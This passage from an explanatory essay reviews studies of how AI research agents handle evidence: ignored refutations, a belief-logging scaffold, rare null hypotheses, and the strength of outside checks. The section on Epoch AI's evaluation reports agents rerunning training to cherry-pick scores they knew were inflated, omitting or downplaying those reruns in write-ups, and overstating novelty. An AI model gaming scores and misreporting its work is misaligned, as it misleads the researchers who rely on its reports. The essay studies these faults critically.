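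The analysis is also about success, which isn't the same as using evidence well. All the graphs came from one scaffold, in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, so they can't show whether the other scaffold changed the agents' habits. Better evidence on the scaffold's effect comes from 773 runs that two experts labeled by hand, using a different set of labels for behaviors such as making things up or trying to validate a result. The choice of model affected most of these behaviors more than the scaffold did.

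The researchers also began new runs with steps from an earlier run, using tasks on which agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The new agent received either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software repeated each tool call so that the results were current, and nothing indicated to the agent that the steps came from another run.

When the task was to build a machine-learning program by a well-known procedure, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. On tasks involving ions and molecular structures, early steps didn't help, and success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run. Most of the work was done by then, so we can learn little from the improvement about the agent's own reasoning.

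Steps from failed runs are more informative. On the ion and structure problems, agents that inherited nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time, even though they could have reconsidered the earlier conclusions. Agents building the machine-learning program still succeeded at least 40% of the time after a similarly bad start.

According to the paper's abstract, the poor reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. This trial doesn't establish that, because it recorded whether agents succeeded, not how they used their evidence.

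### Old models and uncertain labels

All three models are now well behind the best available. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Claude revised after a refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o, so newer models may well do better still. According to Science News, it remains to be seen how reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, would do. GPT-OSS-120B is already a reasoning model, and it had the fewest unused results but also the fewest revisions. Formatting errors affected 41% of its runs, which makes its behavior hard to interpret.

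Some evidence suggests that the problem continues in newer models. When Zhang and Li edited single-cell data to support a different answer from the published one, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often still gave the published answer. This tests the same general weakness but doesn't repeat the measurements in the table, so current rates could be quite different.

The labels are uncertain too. Three experts reviewed Claude's labels and links for 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them. But they judged links that Claude had drawn, while the 68% and 71% figures depend on links that are absent. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure about. It also read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a connection between a result and a much later decision. Both choices would make agents appear to ignore more evidence than they did. The experts also differed in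 strictness, with one rejecting about 13% of the links and another only 0.2%.

An agent can also update without writing anything down. The graph records a new hypothesis if the agent puts it into words, but it can't record a fall in confidence from 80% to 50%. Unrecorded updates explain some of the 71%, but they don't explain the ester case, where the agent stated the refutation and then submitted the refuted answer.

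The most important gap is that the study reports no human results on the same tasks. The researchers say that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, which is plausible, but nobody checked this by labeling chemists' work under the same rules. A chemist who ran 15 tests would probably leave at least one result unused, and the people in Edwards's poker-chip experiments also underreacted to evidence. The study identifies real errors in how agents handle evidence, but it can't show whether agents make them more often than scientists do.

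### Making an agent write down its beliefs

A scaffold could require agents to state each belief they would otherwise leave unstated. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents such a scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a reason for it. Whenever the agent attaches a piece of evidence to a hypothesis, it states a new probability and explains the change.

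The software enforces several rules:

- A probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence. For calculations and analyses, the agent must also certify that the method was sound and the result valid.
- The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 80%, and refuted only if it is at most 20%. It can shelve a hypothesis it can't test further, but has to say why.
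- The agent can refine or merge hypotheses only after they have some evidence or a verdict.
- Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry.

The researchers tested it on three questions about crystals. In each, the agent had to find out which structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. One question was about how two kinds of metal atom arrange themselves in certain oxides. The agent gave a textbook explanation based on the atoms' electrons a 50% probability, then lowered it to 14% after running tests. It proposed a refined version at 58% and later lowered that to 18%. It raised the probability of another idea, that a difference in the atoms' sizes could produce an orderly arrangement, from 45% to 83% after two tests, and included this idea in its final answer.

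These records improve on ordinary logs because a reader can see which test changed the agent's belief and by how much. The rise from 45% to 83%, for example, is an update of 7.8 decibans. A researcher could collect many such updates and check whether they were the right size, as Igoe and colleagues did for hypotheses about biology.

Takahara and Mizoguchi also ran an agent that planned its work but didn't use the protocol. Both agents used GPT-5.5, with three runs each, which gives a small check on a newer model. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. However, the protocol gives an agent a tool for recording probabilities and requires it to use them, whereas the planning agent would have had to state them unprompted, so it may have changed its mind without reporting it.

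The results don't show that the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate. The agent chose its own probabilities and certified its own evidence, and the researchers did not compare the quality of the two agents' final answers. The agent checked its final rules by predicting the preferred structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. But these rules describe the computer model, and nobody compared them with real materials.

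Some of the probabilities also look too high. Hypotheses the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already above the threshold for "supported". If a merged hypothesis includes everything in the earlier ones, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. The agent gave 97% to a final rule with four parts. If the parts were independent, each would need a probability of about 99% for the whole rule to reach 97%. A merged rule may be worded more carefully than the ones it combines, which would justify a higher probability, but the protocol doesn't check this.

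Every hypothesis that started above 70% stayed at or above 50% and ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or may not have tested the ones it rated highly severely enough. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving the agent a false hypothesis with a high starting probability and seeing whether it finds the evidence against it.

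How well the protocol works also depends on the model. On one of the questions, GPT-5.5 produced an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and either gave each one a verdict or shelved it. GPT-4.1 produced an average of four. In one of its three runs, it carried out calculations but never attached the results to a hypothesis, so evidence again went unused even though the scaffold was designed to prevent that.

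### Write-ups that claim more than the experiments found

An agent can also judge its evidence correctly and then misreport it. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress, found this when it tested whether agents could invent a method for training AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and compared their results with a recent human-designed method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

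Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Sol also seemed to have copied existing methods.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and keeping good ones. The transcripts show that both recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were.

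The drug example, in which a single positive trial had a Bayes factor of 16, shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose the investigators ran ten such trials and reported only the best. If the drug does nothing, each trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. If the drug works, at least one positive result is almost certain. The Bayes factor is then about 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5, so a reader who gave the drug a 5% chance of working should raise that to 12% instead of 46%. Readers can make this correction only if they know about the other nine trials.

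In these runs, the agents' working notes described the evidence more accurately than their reports did, which is a different fault from ignoring evidence. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior, but the effect on someone relying on the report is the same.

Newer models did better on the task but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, but it did not disclose this in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the same method but abandoned this correct idea after several negative experiments, which it had perhaps carried out badly. An agent that always revises its view after a negative result will reject correct ideas whenever a faulty test counts against them.

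The evaluation covers only one invention, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of research, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports similar results from two case studies. In each, agents worked on the main question of an unpublished paper and completed the engineering without help, but the paper's authors rejected the result.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

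The hypotheses an agent considers also affect what it can learn. A null hypothesis is the claim that there is no effect or no difference. Most statistical tests use one as a formality, but sometimes a scientist actually predicts no effect, for example from a widely used treatment.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, counted predictions of this second kind. They drew on 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and gave 26 models the background and open question from each paper but not its hypotheses. The models then proposed as many hypotheses as the paper contained. Human authors predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so significantly less often, including research systems that could search the web. In 90.6% of the papers whose human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models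 did.

The human rate is so low that this makes no difference on most papers. The authors also had an advantage, since they might already have seen preliminary results. A model that predicts an effect can still conclude that there is none once the data arrive. The problem arises earlier, when an agent chooses its experiments. An agent that considers five ways a treatment might work could spend its whole budget telling them apart without running the simpler test of whether the treatment works at all.

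Bao and colleagues suggest that publishing practices are part of the cause. Researchers often leave negative results unpublished, so models rarely see them in training. Training models to please users might also contribute, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

Having another model judge the ideas is unlikely to correct the problem. The researchers collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models that rated the same ideas put nearly all of them in the upper middle of the scale, including those the scientists rated harshly. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Two of the models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' hypotheses, by 1.1 and 2.3 points on a nine-point scale.

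These habits may already be affecting the published record. Bao and colleagues examined 39 million abstracts in medicine and social science. The share that reported no null findings or predictions had been falling, but rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise. When the researchers had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts, the share of null statements did not change, so editing alone is an unlikely explanation. If AI did contribute, the effect would compound, because AI-written reviews tend to overstate weak evidence and would draw on a literature with fewer negative results.

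### What outside checks can and can't catch

Agents that handle evidence poorly can still produce valuable results if their output can be tested reliably. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that optimized a piece of graphics-processor code for the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The optimized code beat the best human version by more than 15%, and the expert engineers who had set the task called it "legit". Engineers can run such code and measure its speed, so it hardly matters whether the system ignored some evidence while writing it.

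Suppose an agent's conclusions are right only 10% of the time, and a check accepts 99% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The check has a Bayes factor of 99, so a conclusion that passes is 92% likely to be right, and the agent's carelessness mostly wastes time and computing power. If the check is instead a quick reading that accepts 80% of right conclusions and 50% of wrong ones, its Bayes factor is 1.6, and a conclusion that passes is only 15% likely to be right.

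Some fields can check a result much faster and more conclusively than others. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that a program for checking mathematical proofs either accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. In materials science, a calculation that takes hours gives only a rough indication of whether a material is stable, and trying to make the material can take months and produce results that still need interpretation. They argue that agents already work well as assistants to scientists who choose the problem or interpret the results, but that fully autonomous research in the natural sciences will require developers to train agents differently. Two of these researchers also worked on the study of 25,000 runs.

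Ríos-García and colleagues take the stricter view that the way an agent reasons can't justify the knowledge it produces. This objection is weak for a proof or a fast piece of code, because checking the result is enough to justify it. The objection is much stronger when a check covers only a few cases and the agent generalizes from them. An agent that identified one molecule correctly while ignoring a contradictory spectrum may well get the next one wrong.

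Even an automatic score can be a weak check. Epoch AI's agents had a numerical target and exploited random variation in the score. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automation. A safeguard that takes less work is to rerun the final method several times on fresh data, without letting the agent choose which runs to report.

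Bisht and colleagues also recommend a central registry in which researchers would record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. This would show how many ideas an agent tried before reporting a success and preserve the failures. They cite a study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. For a single project, the scaffold can automatically log every test, so readers don't have to rely on the agent to report them all.
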